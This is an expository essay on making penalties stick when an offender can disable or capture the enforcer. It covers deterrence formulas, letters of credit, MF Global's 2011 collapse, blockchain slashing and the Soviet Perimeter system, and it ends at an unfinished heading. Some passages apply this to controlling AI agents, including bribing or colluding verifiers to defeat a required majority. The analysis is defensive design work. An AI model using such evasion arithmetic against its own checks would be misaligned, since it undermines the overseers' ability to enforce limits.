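# Penalties that still execute when the offender disables the enforcer

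## Why a penalty fails when the offender disables the enforcer

A bond, or collateral, is something of value that a party to an agreement puts up in advance and loses if it breaks the agreement. A tenant's deposit is a bond, as are the larger sums that courts, customs offices and commodity exchanges require. Losing the bond is called forfeiture, and the money may go to the victim, to someone else, or to no one. An enforcer, which may be a person, institution or program, holds the bond, detects and judges the breach, and carries out the forfeiture. If the enforcer cannot act, the bond no longer deters a breach, so a party that foresees this has a reason to disable the enforcer.

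Suppose a trader posts a $1.5 million bond with an exchange as security for honest dealing. The trader could make $1 million by selling goods that do not exist, but the exchange catches 90% of such frauds, so fraud costs the trader $1.35 million on average and honesty is more profitable. Now suppose the trader can pay someone $50,000 to try to knock out the exchange's computers until the contract expires and the bond is returned, and that such attempts work half the time. Fraud still brings in $1 million, but the expected forfeiture falls to $675,000. After paying for the attack, the trader ends up $275,000 better off on average than an honest one, even though the bond and the exchange's ability to detect fraud have not changed.

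The exchange in this story does four jobs, and the trader needs to break only one of them:

- **Noticing the breach.** If the trader can wipe the delivery records, no complaint ever starts.
- **Judging it.** A tribunal that cannot meet reaches no verdict.
- **Holding the bond.** A trader who can get the money out of the vault early no longer cares what the tribunal decides.
- **Moving the bond.** A verdict that no bank or computer carries out leaves the money where it was.

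The four jobs run in series, so the penalty fails if any one of them fails. If each job independently has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a determined attack, all four survive only about 66 per cent of the time. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for binding agreements between AI agents, condenses this requirement to a remedy with a trigger that can be settled from the records and an execution routine that is available when needed. If the available observations cannot reveal a failure, the parties need more evidence or must openly accept the risk.

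### The deterrence condition

The arithmetic of the example comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that a person offends when the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources in other ways. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, start with the simplest case, in which a fine always follows the offence and a person commits the harmful act if and only if the gain exceeds the fine. When detection is uncertain, the person weighs the fine by the chance of paying it. For a bond B, a gain from cheating G and a chance of detection d, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when dB ≥ G.

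That inequality leaves out the trader's other move. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can spend resources on lowering their chance of being caught and fined, and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. For an attack on the enforcer two more quantities are enough: the cost c of the attempt and its chance of success s. An attacker who succeeds keeps the bond, and one who fails faces the usual chance of losing it. Compliance pays when

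d(1 − s)B + c ≥ G.

The simpler condition dB ≥ G must also hold, because a trader may cheat without buying an attack. An attack is worth buying only if it saves more than it costs, that is, if dsB > c. The formula also assumes that the trader cares only about money and that detection and the attack are independent. The independence assumption favors the designer, because an attack that brings down the exchange may well destroy the evidence too.

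With G at $1 million, d at 0.9 and c at $50,000, the smallest bond that keeps the trader honest depends almost entirely on s.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Smallest sufficient bond |
|---|---|
| No attack possible | $1.1 million |
| 0.5 | $2.1 million |
| 0.9 | $10.6 million |
| 0.99 | $106 million |
| 0.999 | $1.06 billion |
| 1 | None, unless c alone exceeds G |

A bigger bond works against an attacker who often fails to disable the enforcer; if the attack succeeds half the time, doubling the bond is about enough. Problems start near the bottom of the table, where the required bond grows in proportion to 1/(1 − s), with s being the attack's success rate. A designer who believes s is 0.99 when it is 0.999 will ask for a tenth of the bond needed, and nobody can measure s that precisely before an attack has happened. The trader may also not have the money. Polinsky and Shavell cap the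 fine at the offender's wealth and show that deterrence falls short when the cap is too low, and a trader whose best fraud is worth $1 million is unlikely to have $106 million to deposit. Even a rich, honest trader would resent the bond, because at a capital cost of 5 per cent a year it would cost $5.3 million annually to guard against a $1 million fraud.

Large bonds have a further drawback, which Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, describes for legal penalties in general. A heavier sanction discourages the violation, but it also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on escaping. The effect is strongest after the violation. A trader who plans the fraud rationally will never spend more than $1 million on it, because that is the most there is to gain. Once the trader has cheated and has the gain, the remaining decision is how much to spend on saving the bond. With $106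 million at stake and an attack that works 99 times in 100, it is worth spending up to $94 million. Sanchirico notes that innocent people also spend effort on avoiding wrongful liability, so a trader who merely fears a false accusation may start looking at the exchange's defences.

Punishing the attack separately does not solve this problem. Sanchirico objects that heavier sentences for obstruction of justice encourage offenders to cover up less, but also to hide any covering up they still do. A second bond against attacking the enforcer would have the same weakness, and would need its own enforcer. Sanchirico prefers to restructure investigation and procedure so that evasion becomes harder, for instance by exploiting how easily conspiracies fall apart. For bonds, the equivalent is to lower s, the attack's chance of success, or raise c, its cost. At s = 0.99, every dollar added to c reduces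 the required bond by $111, and lowering s to 0.9 reduces it by $95 million. Once c exceeds G, no planned attack is worth making however likely it is to succeed, and an ordinary bond of $1.1 million is enough.

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a Nobel lecture on the design of economic institutions, helps show what the simple inequality misses. Rules define a set of legal moves, but people play what Hurwicz calls the true game, which contains every feasible move, legal or not. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. Crippling the exchange is a move in the true game, so a designer who has compared only fraud with honest trading has not shown that enforcement will succeed.

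Models of bonds often implicitly set s at zero. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), which studies markets of AI agents, subtracts the forfeited stake from the cheat's payoff as a certain loss. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) leaves the design of bonds and escrow to future work and states that its formal results hold under any enforcement mechanism that faithfully implements the prescribed limits. This is a fair simplification if the question is how large a penalty should be, but it excludes the case in which the agent can disable the enforcer.

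### Incapacitation and capture

An offender can defeat an enforcer by incapacitating it or by capturing it, and the two call for different defences. An incapacitated enforcer cannot act because the attacker has destroyed, silenced, bankrupted, crashed or disconnected it, as when the trader knocks out the exchange's computers. A captured enforcer acts for the offender. If a trader steals the password of the official who releases bonds, the exchange has been captured but may appear to work normally for some time.

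Capture is worse, partly because the thief can also take whatever else the enforcer holds. Suppose the exchange holds $20 million belonging to other traders. If T is this extra loot, the condition becomes d(1 − s)B + c ≥ G + sT. With s at 0.5, the required bond rises from $2.1 million to about $24 million. The thief could also be an outsider with no bond to forfeit, who would spend $50,000 for an expected $10 million.

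A captured enforcer can also punish the innocent, which weakens deterrence by making honesty less safe. If honest traders face a 10 per cent chance of losing their bonds, cheating raises the risk only from 10 to 90 per cent, and the bond needed to deter cheating when there is no attack rises from $1.1 million to $1.25 million.

Where several parties share the judging, detection tends to fail abruptly once enough of them are captured. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for economies of AI agents, has redundant checkers examine each piece of work. If m of the k checkers collude and each honest checker has a chance p of spotting a subtle manipulation, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^(k − m) as long as the honest checkers still form the required majority, and zero otherwise. With three checkers, a required majority of two, and p at one half, the chance of detection is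 87.5 per cent when all three are honest. Bribing one checker lowers it only to 75 per cent, but bribing a second lowers it to zero because the one honest checker left falls short of the required majority.

### What happens to the bond if nobody acts

Every bond has a default outcome, which is what happens to it if nobody acts. When the offender might disable the enforcer, this default matters more than almost any other term in the agreement. Three versions of the trader's contract that differ in a single line illustrate this.

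In one version, used in the example above, the exchange returns the bond at expiry unless it has found a breach. This is a natural design, since honest people want their money back without a fuss, but it lets a trader who commits a breach recover the bond by keeping the exchange silent until the expiry date. The pseudocode in Delegation Risk Framework's *Incentive Patterns*, a catalogue of designs for controlling AI agents, works this way. Its release step checks that the lock period has elapsed, then returns whatever remains after earlier penalties. The pseudocode also pauses further penalties during an appeal, so as written, it could let an offender contest a small penalty, silence the arbitrator and wait for the lock period to end.

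Alternatively, the bond stays locked until the exchange gives a ruling. The trader then gains very little from the exchange's silence. If the exchange recovers, it can still judge the fraud, though records and memories may have decayed, so d may have fallen. If it never recovers, the trader never gets the money back, which for the trader is as bad as forfeiture.

In the harshest version, the trader forfeits the bond at expiry unless the exchange releases it. Attacking the exchange is then self-defeating, because a successful attack turns a 90 per cent chance of losing $1.5 million into a certainty. But honest traders also lose their bonds if the exchange fails without being attacked. If the chance of such a failure is 1 per cent a year, it costs each of them an expected $15,000 a year. A rival may also disable the exchange out of malice, or for profit if the rival receives the forfeited money.

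So disabling the enforcer lets the offender escape the penalty only if the bond is returned by default. None of the three versions protects against someone taking control of the exchange, since whoever controls it can sign the release.

The deterrence condition includes what the offender loses but not who receives it. A burned bond, which is destroyed when forfeited, therefore deters just as well as a bond paid to the victim, and it removes the rival's financial motive for silencing the exchange or making a false accusation. But it compensates nobody, so the buyers who paid $1 million for goods that did not exist need a separate arrangement to recover their money.

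### Four families of design

Designs that try to collect from a capable offender fall into four families, and real systems often mix them.

**Independent custody** puts the bond with a bank or other custodian that neither party controls. Bringing down the exchange no longer frees the money, so the trader must also defeat a second institution, which raises c.

Automatic execution transfers the bond by a fixed rule, without waiting for an official who might be absent or corrupt. Hurwicz's example is a parking-lot device that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by an unauthorised exit. It works without a guard as long as the spikes are in working order.

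**Distributed enforcement** divides the jobs of enforcement among many parties, so an attacker has to defeat a large share of them together. In k-of-n control, for example, any k of n key holders must approve before assets move. Hurwicz imagines three guards in a circle, each watching another, which avoids an endless chain of guards guarding guards. These arrangements work only if the parties don't fail from the same cause.

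**A dead man's switch** acts when an expected signal from its operator stops. The missing signal triggers the penalty, as in the harshest version of the trader's contract, so the switch is prone to the same false alarms.

### Blockchains, keys and signatures

Much of the recent experience with automatic and distributed enforcement comes from blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that has no central owner and is kept in identical copies on many computers (nodes). The nodes gather new transactions into blocks, and each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before it. Altering an old entry changes its block's fingerprint and breaks the link to the blocks that follow, so the other nodes can detect and reject the change. Destroying one copy doesn't stop the ledger, because the other nodes keep running. This holds best for permissionless blockchains, which anyone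 can join. In a permissioned blockchain, an organisation or consortium decides who takes part. These controlling entities are an obvious first target for an attacker because, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute, they can in principle block transactions or alter policies.

Ownership on a blockchain depends on keys. Each user has a private key, which is a secret number, and a mathematically related public key that anyone may see. By design, working out the private key from the public one is too hard to be practical. To send money, the user's software combines the transaction with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature against the public key to confirm that the sender holds the private key, without ever seeing it. The nodes also check that the transaction is correctly formatted, follows the protocol's rules and spends assets that exist,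 but the signature is their only evidence that the owner approved it. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Blockchain Technology Overview* that a thief who steals a private key has full access to the assets under it, and that the network generally cannot undo the thief's transfers. An owner who loses the key also loses the assets.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules. Ethereum, a large permissionless blockchain, runs many of them. Its documentation, in *Introduction to smart contracts*, borrows Nick Szabo's comparison to a vending machine, which delivers a snack in return for the right coins and the right button press, without a shopkeeper. A smart contract can hold a bond and transfer it, but it can detect and judge an offence only when the evidence is on the blockchain, because it cannot observe the outside world.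 If the trader's fraud is an empty warehouse, an outside service called an oracle has to report it to the contract, and the trader can attack the oracle instead.

On Ethereum, validators decide which blocks to add. They post a bond for the right to propose blocks and vote on them. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, another page of the documentation, gives the bond as 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency. If a validator cheats, for example by casting contradictory votes, the network can destroy part or all of the bond. This penalty, called slashing, is a burned bond that the other validators' computers enforce.

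Attackers can incapacitate or capture an enforcer that runs on a blockchain. Flooding nodes with traffic incapacitates it, and NIST reports that on private blockchains such attacks can slow the ledger and in extreme cases make it inaccessible. Stealing a private key, or tricking its holder into signing the wrong transaction, captures it. NIST also reports that attackers increasingly target people and signing procedures instead of relying only on bugs in smart contracts. Unlike flooding, a stolen key lets the thief issue instructions, because every node that checks the signature finds it valid and carries them out.

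## Letters of credit and segregated custody: a bank or custodian holds the money

Merchants commonly used banks to protect themselves against unreliable counterparties long before blockchains. A standby letter of credit (a "standby") is a bank's own promise to pay a named party up to a fixed sum if that party presents certain documents, usually a signed statement that someone else has defaulted. If the trader from the earlier example used one, the exchange would hold the bank's promise instead of keeping $1.5 million in its own vault. Whether the trader could still gain by disabling the exchange would then depend on the standby's terms, chiefly those on expiry.

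### From application to payment

The trader (the applicant) asks a bank to issue the standby and agrees to repay whatever the bank pays out. Once the standby leaves the bank's control, it binds the bank (the issuer), which cannot cancel it without the consent of the exchange (the beneficiary).

In the United States, *U.C.C. Article 5* (1995) governs letters of credit. It is part of the Uniform Commercial Code, and every state has enacted it. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, publishes two sets of rules that apply when a letter of credit names them. *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600, mainly serves trade in goods, while *International Standby Practices*, known as ISP98, covers standby letters of credit.

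Suppose the exchange catches the trader selling goods that do not exist. It signs a demand for $1.5 million and a statement that the trader has defaulted, and delivers both to the place named in the standby before the expiry date. The exchange does not have to prove the default. If the standby doesn't specify the statement's wording, ISP98 accepts a signed and dated declaration that payment is due because an event described in the standby has occurred. A clerk at the bank compares the papers with the standby's terms, and if they appear to match, the bank pays and recovers the money from the trader. Short lists of documents work best. The ICC's *ISBP 821 Revision Draft 2* (2025), draft guidance on examining documents, warns that excessive detail often delays payment.

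The bank has to decide quickly. UCP 600 allows at most five banking days after presentation, and the UCC allows a reasonable time of no more than seven business days. Under ISP98, three business days is always reasonable and more than seven never is. A bank that refuses must list the discrepancies, and if it misses the deadline it can no longer rely on them, although under the UCC it can still object to fraud, forgery or lateness. At this stage, then, a bank's failure to respond favours the beneficiary. A trader who paralyses the bank's document department for two weeks delays the payment, but may also leave the bank obliged to pay a demand it could have rejected for a clerical error.

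### Why the bank ignores the dispute

The standby's main strength is the independence principle, under which the bank's duty to pay does not depend on the contract between the trader and the exchange. Harfield, in *Identity Crises in Letter of Credit Law*, calls this the cornerstone of the instrument's utility. Under UCP 600, "Banks deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". Under ISP98, the issuer must pay even if it cannot recover the money from the applicant, so the trader's bankruptcy leaves the exchange's claim intact. All three sets of rules also require the bank to disregard conditions that no document can show. A clause making the standby payable "only if the trader really cheated" has no effect unless it names a document that would establish the cheating.

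Under this arrangement, no tribunal has to rule before the penalty is paid. The exchange detects and judges the fraud, the bank holds and moves the money, and a trader who disagrees has to pay first and sue afterwards. However, an exchange that lies also gets paid. UCP 600 frees the bank from liability for false documents, so an honest trader bears the risk of a false claim.

Courts do stop payment in extreme cases. An English judge raised the idea in an aside in 1922, but according to a paper from the Supreme Court of New South Wales (1984), the English courts did not take it up for another thirty-five years. The leading American decision is the New York Supreme Court's *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941). Chester Sztejn and a partner had agreed to buy bristles from a company in Lucknow, India, and their bank issued a letter of credit for part of the price. The seller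 shipped fifty cases with invoices and a bill of lading that described bristles, but according to Sztejn, the cases held cowhair and rubbish. A second bank, collecting for the seller, presented the documents and argued that only they mattered.

Justice Shientag let Sztejn's case go ahead. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that the unproven allegations of fraud were true. The ruling was narrow. Poor-quality bristles would have been an ordinary breach of warranty, which would not have concerned the bank, but this seller had allegedly shipped nothing that the buyers ordered, and had done so intentionally. The issuing bank had learned of the fraud before paying and did not want to pay. If the presenting bank had been a holder in due course, meaning roughly that it had bought the draft (the written order to pay) in good faith, it would have collected despite the fraud.

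The UCC keeps most of these limits. The fraud must be material, and the issuer must still pay certain innocent parties, such as a second bank that has already honoured its own promise in good faith. A court may block payment only if, among other conditions, the applicant is more likely than not to prove the fraud and the beneficiary is adequately protected against loss from the order. These conditions matter because a trader with no better defence may allege fraud to gain time. Some applicants meet them. In *Brenntag International Chemicals Inc. v Bank of India* (2000), a court blocked payment under a standby because of fraud, although the issuer had already refused to pay because of discrepancies.

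### If the beneficiary is the one disabled

If the exchange cannot send its demand, the standby eventually lapses. UCP 600 requires an expiry date, and ISP98 requires either a date or a right for the issuer to end the standby on notice or payment. Under New York's version of the relevant UCC section (New York State Senate, *Issuance, amendment, cancellation, and duration*), a standby with no expiry date lasts one year, and one described as perpetual lasts five. A bank has good reason to enforce the date because it cannot claim reimbursement if it pays on a late demand without the applicant's consent (LexisNexis, 2018).

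The trader therefore still goes free if nobody presents a demand before the standby expires, which is the default that suits an attacker. But preventing a demand is now harder. The exchange can make one without its computers, because it needs only one authorised person with a signed letter, which an agent may deliver. The attack must also last until the standby expires, which can be well after the contract ends. Suppose an attack that keeps the exchange and all its agents from presenting a demand costs $50,000 a week and has an even chance of success, and the standby runs for twelve weeks after the contract ends. The attack then costs $600,000, and an ordinary bond of $1.1 million is enough, whereas the original $50,000 attack required one of $2.1 million. With the smaller bond, even a trader who has already cheated would spend more on the attack than it could be expected to save. A standby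 that expires when the contract does lacks the protection of those extra weeks.

Destroying the exchange as a company does not end the claim. Under the New York State Senate's *Transfer by operation of law* (2014), a beneficiary's successor may sign the documents and collect the money, either openly or in the beneficiary's name. ISP98 includes heirs, liquidators, trustees and receivers among those who may claim, and lets the bank delay payment until it has proof of their appointment. The successor may send that proof after the standby expires but must demand payment by the expiry date. If the standby expires in two weeks and a court takes three to appoint a liquidator, the liquidator will be too late to claim the money.

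An impostor could also exploit succession, because the New York rule does not require the bank to check that a purported successor is genuine. But a forged demand does less damage here than a stolen key does on a blockchain, because under the UCC a bank that pays against a beneficiary's forged signature still owes the real beneficiary, though it can recover the money from the applicant. A dishonest trader would do better to forge the exchange's consent to cancelling the standby. ISP98 allows the bank to ask for the original standby, a verified signature and even a legal opinion before it accepts such a consent, but leaves the choice of checks to the bank.

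One common way to push back the expiry date is an automatic-extension, or evergreen, clause, which renews the standby for another term unless the issuer gives notice that it will not. The drafter has to spell out the extension, because under ISP98, banks must disregard the word "evergreen" on its own unless the context gives it a meaning. If nobody acts, the clause extends the bond but does not pay anyone, and the trader may press the bank to send the notice while the exchange is down. Beneficiaries often negotiate a right to draw the full amount when they receive such a notice, but someone must still be there to read it and make the draw.

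An "extend or pay" demand puts more pressure on the trader. As expiry approaches, the exchange asks the bank to either extend the standby or pay it. ISP98 treats the request as a demand for payment, which the exchange withdraws if the bank issues the extension. The trader can either agree to keep the bond in place or lose it now. The bank still examines this demand like any other, so if the standby requires a statement that the trader has defaulted, an exchange that only has suspicions cannot honestly sign one.

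An attacker could also shut the bank's office, and the choice of rules may then decide who gets the money. Under UCP 600, a bank that reopens after a riot, an act of terrorism or any other interruption beyond its control will not pay under a credit that expired in the meantime. Under ISP98, if the place of presentation is closed on the last business day for presenting documents, the beneficiary has until thirty days after it reopens, unless the standby provides otherwise. A trader who can shut the bank for the final week therefore avoids payment under UCP 600 but only delays it under ISP98. The ISP98 rule refers to a closed place, so it is less clear what happens if the office is open but its computers are down. A careful drafter would cover that case expressly.

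### Escrow agents

An escrow agent takes the money and holds it until agreed conditions are met. The agent doesn't have to judge anything if the condition is a joint letter from both parties or a court order. But if the condition is delivery of goods of the agreed quality, the agent has to decide whether the seller met it, and the losing side may sue. Agents usually protect themselves by refusing to release the money while the parties disagree, or by paying it into court and leaving the dispute to be settled there. A dishonest trader can therefore stall an escrow for months with a letter of objection, when a standby letter of credit would have paid in about a week.

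Escrow works better than a standby letter of credit against a trader who silences the exchange, because the money stays locked unless the agreement has a release date. A standby suits a beneficiary that will be able to make a demand but cannot wait through a long dispute, while escrow suits one that might disappear for a while but can tolerate delay.

### Keeping the collateral out of the custodian's bankruptcy

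Whoever holds actual money or securities may go bankrupt, and the holder's creditors will want whatever they find. Lawyers call custody bankruptcy-remote when it is designed to keep the assets out of those creditors' reach. There are several ways to do this:

- **A segregated account** holds customers' assets apart from the custodian's own. The label and the paperwork count: in a 2012 complaint against the futures broker MBF, the CFTC, the US futures regulator, objected that an account with customer money lacked a proper title and that MBF had no letters from the bank acknowledging its status.
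- **A trust** splits ownership. The trustee has legal title, but must use the assets for the beneficiaries, and the trustee's personal creditors generally cannot take them.
- **A special-purpose entity** is a company that owns the collateral and does almost nothing else. Its charter restricts new debts, and often requires an independent director's consent before it can file for bankruptcy.

All of these become weaker if the custodian may use the assets. In rehypothecation, or reuse of collateral, a custodian pledges a customer's securities to secure its own borrowing. Normally the customer later gets equivalent securities back. If the custodian fails first, the lender can sell the pledged securities, and the customer may be left with a claim against a bankrupt company. Owners often consent to reuse because it makes the service cheaper, but it is poorly suited to a bond that must be available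 in a crisis.

### MF Global, 2011

The New York futures broker MF Global took customers' money out of segregated accounts in October 2011 and could not put it all back. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties*, filed in 2013, describes how segregation was supposed to work. A broker had to keep enough in these accounts at all times to cover everything it owed to customers trading on US exchanges. Because this amount moved with market prices, brokers added a cushion of their own money, which they could lawfully withdraw. The cushion sat in the same accounts as customers' money, and only a daily calculation, due by noon on the next business day, distinguished the two amounts. For customers trading on foreign exchanges, an "alternative method" let the broker set aside less than it owed.

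MF Global needed cash. Under Jon Corzine, chief executive from 2010, its holdings of European government bonds had reached nearly $7 billion, more than four and a half times its equity, according to the *Report of the Trustee's Investigation and Recommendations* from James W. Giddens, the trustee who liquidated the firm (summarised on PR Newswire, 2012). As confidence fell, counterparties demanded more collateral and customers withdrew their money. The firm had long borrowed from the cushion during the day, less than $50 million at a time. *Status Update From The Office Of James W. Giddens* (2012), published by SIPC, the body that protects customers of failed US brokerage firms, describes how these transfers grew, apparently on the assumption that the money would return by evening.

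On Wednesday 26 October, according to the CFTC, staff moved more than $500 million out of the accounts, although the latest report showed a cushion of almost $300 million. They got only $325 million back that evening, and the accounts closed over $298 million short. The firm's own figures showed a surplus of $116 million because it had failed to record $415 million of transfers properly. The next day staff moved out at least another $525 million. Bank of New York Mellon asked whether the transfer of $325 million of this complied with the rules. It released the money after the assistant treasurer, Edith O'Brien, replied that it was "not required to be segregated intra-day". By the close the shortfall exceeded $413 million.

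The parent company filed for bankruptcy on 31 October. A staff report of the U.S. House of Representatives (2012) gives the final figure for missing customer money as $1.6 billion, up from $700 million in early reports. About $900 million of the final figure was missing from domestic accounts, and about $700 million related to trading on foreign exchanges. MF Global admitted liability in a consent order announced in the CFTC's *Release Number 6776-13* (2013). In 2017, a court ordered Corzine to pay a $5 million penalty and O'Brien to pay $500,000, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in New York Orders Jon S. Corzine to Pay* (2017).

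This was capture from the inside, because the independent bank that held the accounts took its instructions from MF Global and, when it had doubts, asked MF Global about them. On paper, segregation protected the customers from the broker's creditors, but the broker could still move the money.

Customers recovered all their property, but slowly. Within days of the bankruptcy, the trustee transferred 10,000 accounts and about $1.5 billion of collateral to other brokers. By January 2012, retail customers with US futures positions had received 72 per cent of their segregated property, according to SIPC. The Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform* puts the figure for US futures customers at 89 per cent by June 2013. The distribution that brought all customers to 100 per cent began on 4 April 2014, almost two and a half years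 after the collapse (SIPC 2014). When the liquidation ended in February 2016, customers had received $6.9 billion, according to SIPC's *Customers See Full Assets Restored as MF Global Liquidation Ends* (2016).

SIPC's president took this as proof that the law protecting customers works very well, but it is better evidence for the bankruptcy process than for segregation. InvestmentNews' *MF Global starts final repayments of 100% of customer claims* reports that the final payment depended on a temporary loan from the firm's general estate. Customers were therefore made whole partly because the firm still had other assets, and a bankrupt custodian without them could not have done the same.

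Hughes (2014), in *The Two Hundred Million Dollar Question*, recounts that two customers had given MF Global standbys instead of cash, ConocoPhillips for $205 million and Koch Supply & Trading for $20 million. MF Global was the beneficiary, but its staff could not spend this money because it had never entered the broker's accounts. ConocoPhillips never defaulted, and its standbys expired undrawn, according to the ICC's *2012 LC Case Summaries* (2012). After MF Global collapsed, the trustee nevertheless wanted to count the standbys' face value as customer property, so that the two companies would share the shortfall with customers who had paid cash. At the 72 per cent recovery of January 2012, ConocoPhillips would have borne about $57 million of the shortfall. Hughes thinks the trustee should have won, but the case settled without a ruling, and it is still an open question whether a standby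 keeps an innocent applicant out of the beneficiary's bankruptcy.

### What the bank itself depends on

The exchange can still collect on a standby letter of credit if the trader is insolvent and the exchange's whole collections department has been destroyed, provided someone with authority reaches the bank in time. It cannot collect if the issuing bank fails, because the letter is a promise and usually has no separate fund behind it. The exchange can ask a second bank to confirm the letter by adding its own promise. The trader must then disable both banks, though a banking crisis or an outage in a shared payment network could disable them at once.

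Working courts are just as necessary, because they appoint the liquidator who makes the demand and force a reluctant bank to honour it. Authentic documents are harder to guarantee as presentation moves online. ISP98 still assumes paper unless the standby says otherwise, except that banks and members of SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, can send a bare demand electronically. The ICC's current edition of UCP 600 includes a supplement for electronic presentation, eUCP Version 2.1. An exchange whose offices have burned down could use electronic presentation to claim from another city. But the bank must then authenticate a file, and an attacker could forge or block electronic messages instead of intercepting a courier.

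## Dead man's switches, from the Soviet Perimeter system to smart contracts

An attacker can still escape the penalty under a standby letter of credit by keeping every claimant quiet until it expires. A dead man's switch prevents this by making silence the trigger. Train drivers have long used a simple version, a pedal that applies the brakes when released. The best-known elaborate version protected a threat of nuclear retaliation. Its designers faced the exchange's problem on a larger scale, since the attacker's best move was to destroy whoever would order the punishment.

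### How Perimeter worked

By the late 1970s Soviet leaders feared a decapitation strike, a nuclear attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order a response. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, explained why to Daily Kos (2009). In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put the Soviet leadership among the targets, and Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. NATO was also about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin thought they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Soviet communications were also fragile. A. S. Kalashnikov, who had chaired the missile forces' science committee, calculated that after a full-scale attack the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. Blair (2014) judged that either side could easily have killed the other's decision makers or cut them off from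 their weapons.

The Soviet answer was Perimeter. Development began in 1974, and the system entered service in January 1985. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together its operation from interviews with Russians who had designed and run it, and US officials confirmed key details. It worked in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sends a radio station near Moscow a message with part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switches the system on.
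2. Sensors at the station watch for nuclear explosions nearby, while other equipment checks for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If there are explosions and the line is dead, the station assembles a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Command rockets take off from those sites and fly over the missile fields for about thirty minutes, broadcasting the order.
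5. The nuclear missiles receive it and launch, with no help from their local crews.

The radio chain is the best-documented part of Perimeter. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched forty minutes apart. According to Blair, a radio station sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and that rocket relayed it in flight to a second missile, which then flew to Kamchatka. Tracking data can confirm both launches, but not whether a person or a circuit triggered the first.

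### How automatic was it?

Historians depend on interviews to determine whether the Soviet Perimeter system could launch automatically, and the witnesses contradict one another. Hines and Mishulovich's *Interview with Colonel General* records a December 1992 conversation with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces. Korobushin said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would launch the command rockets, so that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Asked about earthquakes, he said the system was off and the military would activate it only in a crisis.

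Nine months later the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told a different story in an interview collected for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on the recommendation of Korobushin, the same general who had described it as working. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had explored such triggers and dropped them as too dangerous and unreliable. Several interviewees nevertheless insisted that the automatic trigger was in place, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). The records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are based on notes, and both men were recalling events from years before.

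Hoffman told Daily Kos that the Soviets planned a fully automatic system, the "Dead Hand" proper, but backed off and instead put three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground. The officers had authority to launch if all three conditions on a checklist were met: the system was on, contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired* in 2009, also told KPBS (2009) that a junior official in a bunker would make the final decision.

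The two accounts are not fully independent. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that Thompson spoke at length with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the missile forces, who is also the Perimeter veteran Hoffman names. Still, a design with a crew fits the accounts of Surikov and Danilevich, and Blair also mentions a small team, although he gives it only mechanical tasks. A crewed design is the most likely version, and Korobushin's testimony is the main evidence against it.

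It is unclear how much the crew mattered. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, cites Hoffman's view that well-drilled officers would simply have pressed the button. Yarynich hoped that they might refuse, because retaliating would be pointless once half the globe was in ruins. If he was right, the crew reduced the risk of a mistaken launch but also made the promised retaliation less certain.

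### Delegating instead of automating

Britain delegates the response to its submarine commanders. Each new prime minister writes letters of last resort, sealed instructions kept in a safe aboard each of the country's missile submarines. A commander who loses contact with London and concludes that an attack has destroyed the government opens the letter and follows it. One reported test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander. Outsiders never learn which, because officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

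An earthquake cannot set off a letter, as it might an automatic trigger that depends on sensors and wiring. But the letters work only if the commander correctly interprets the loss of contact and then obeys. According to Blair, the United States also chose delegation, giving its military commanders authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

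Zhang (2026), in *Dead Hand of Revenge*, attributes a state's choice between delegation and automation to three forces acting jointly: a trade-off between revenge and deterrence, domestic politics, and the national culture of risk. Zhang's cases are the Soviet Union and the United States, so extending the explanation to Britain is a guess, though a plausible one. A government that fears disobedient officers more than faulty sensors has a reason to automate, and Britain has had little cause to fear that its submarine commanders would disobey. But with only a few nuclear states to compare, the effects of the three forces are hard to separate.

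Zhang's distinction between revenge and deterrence is also useful for bonds. A switch that fires after the leadership is dead delivers revenge even if no one expected it to fire, but it deters only if the opponent expected it to.

### The opponent must know, and must be unable to turn it off

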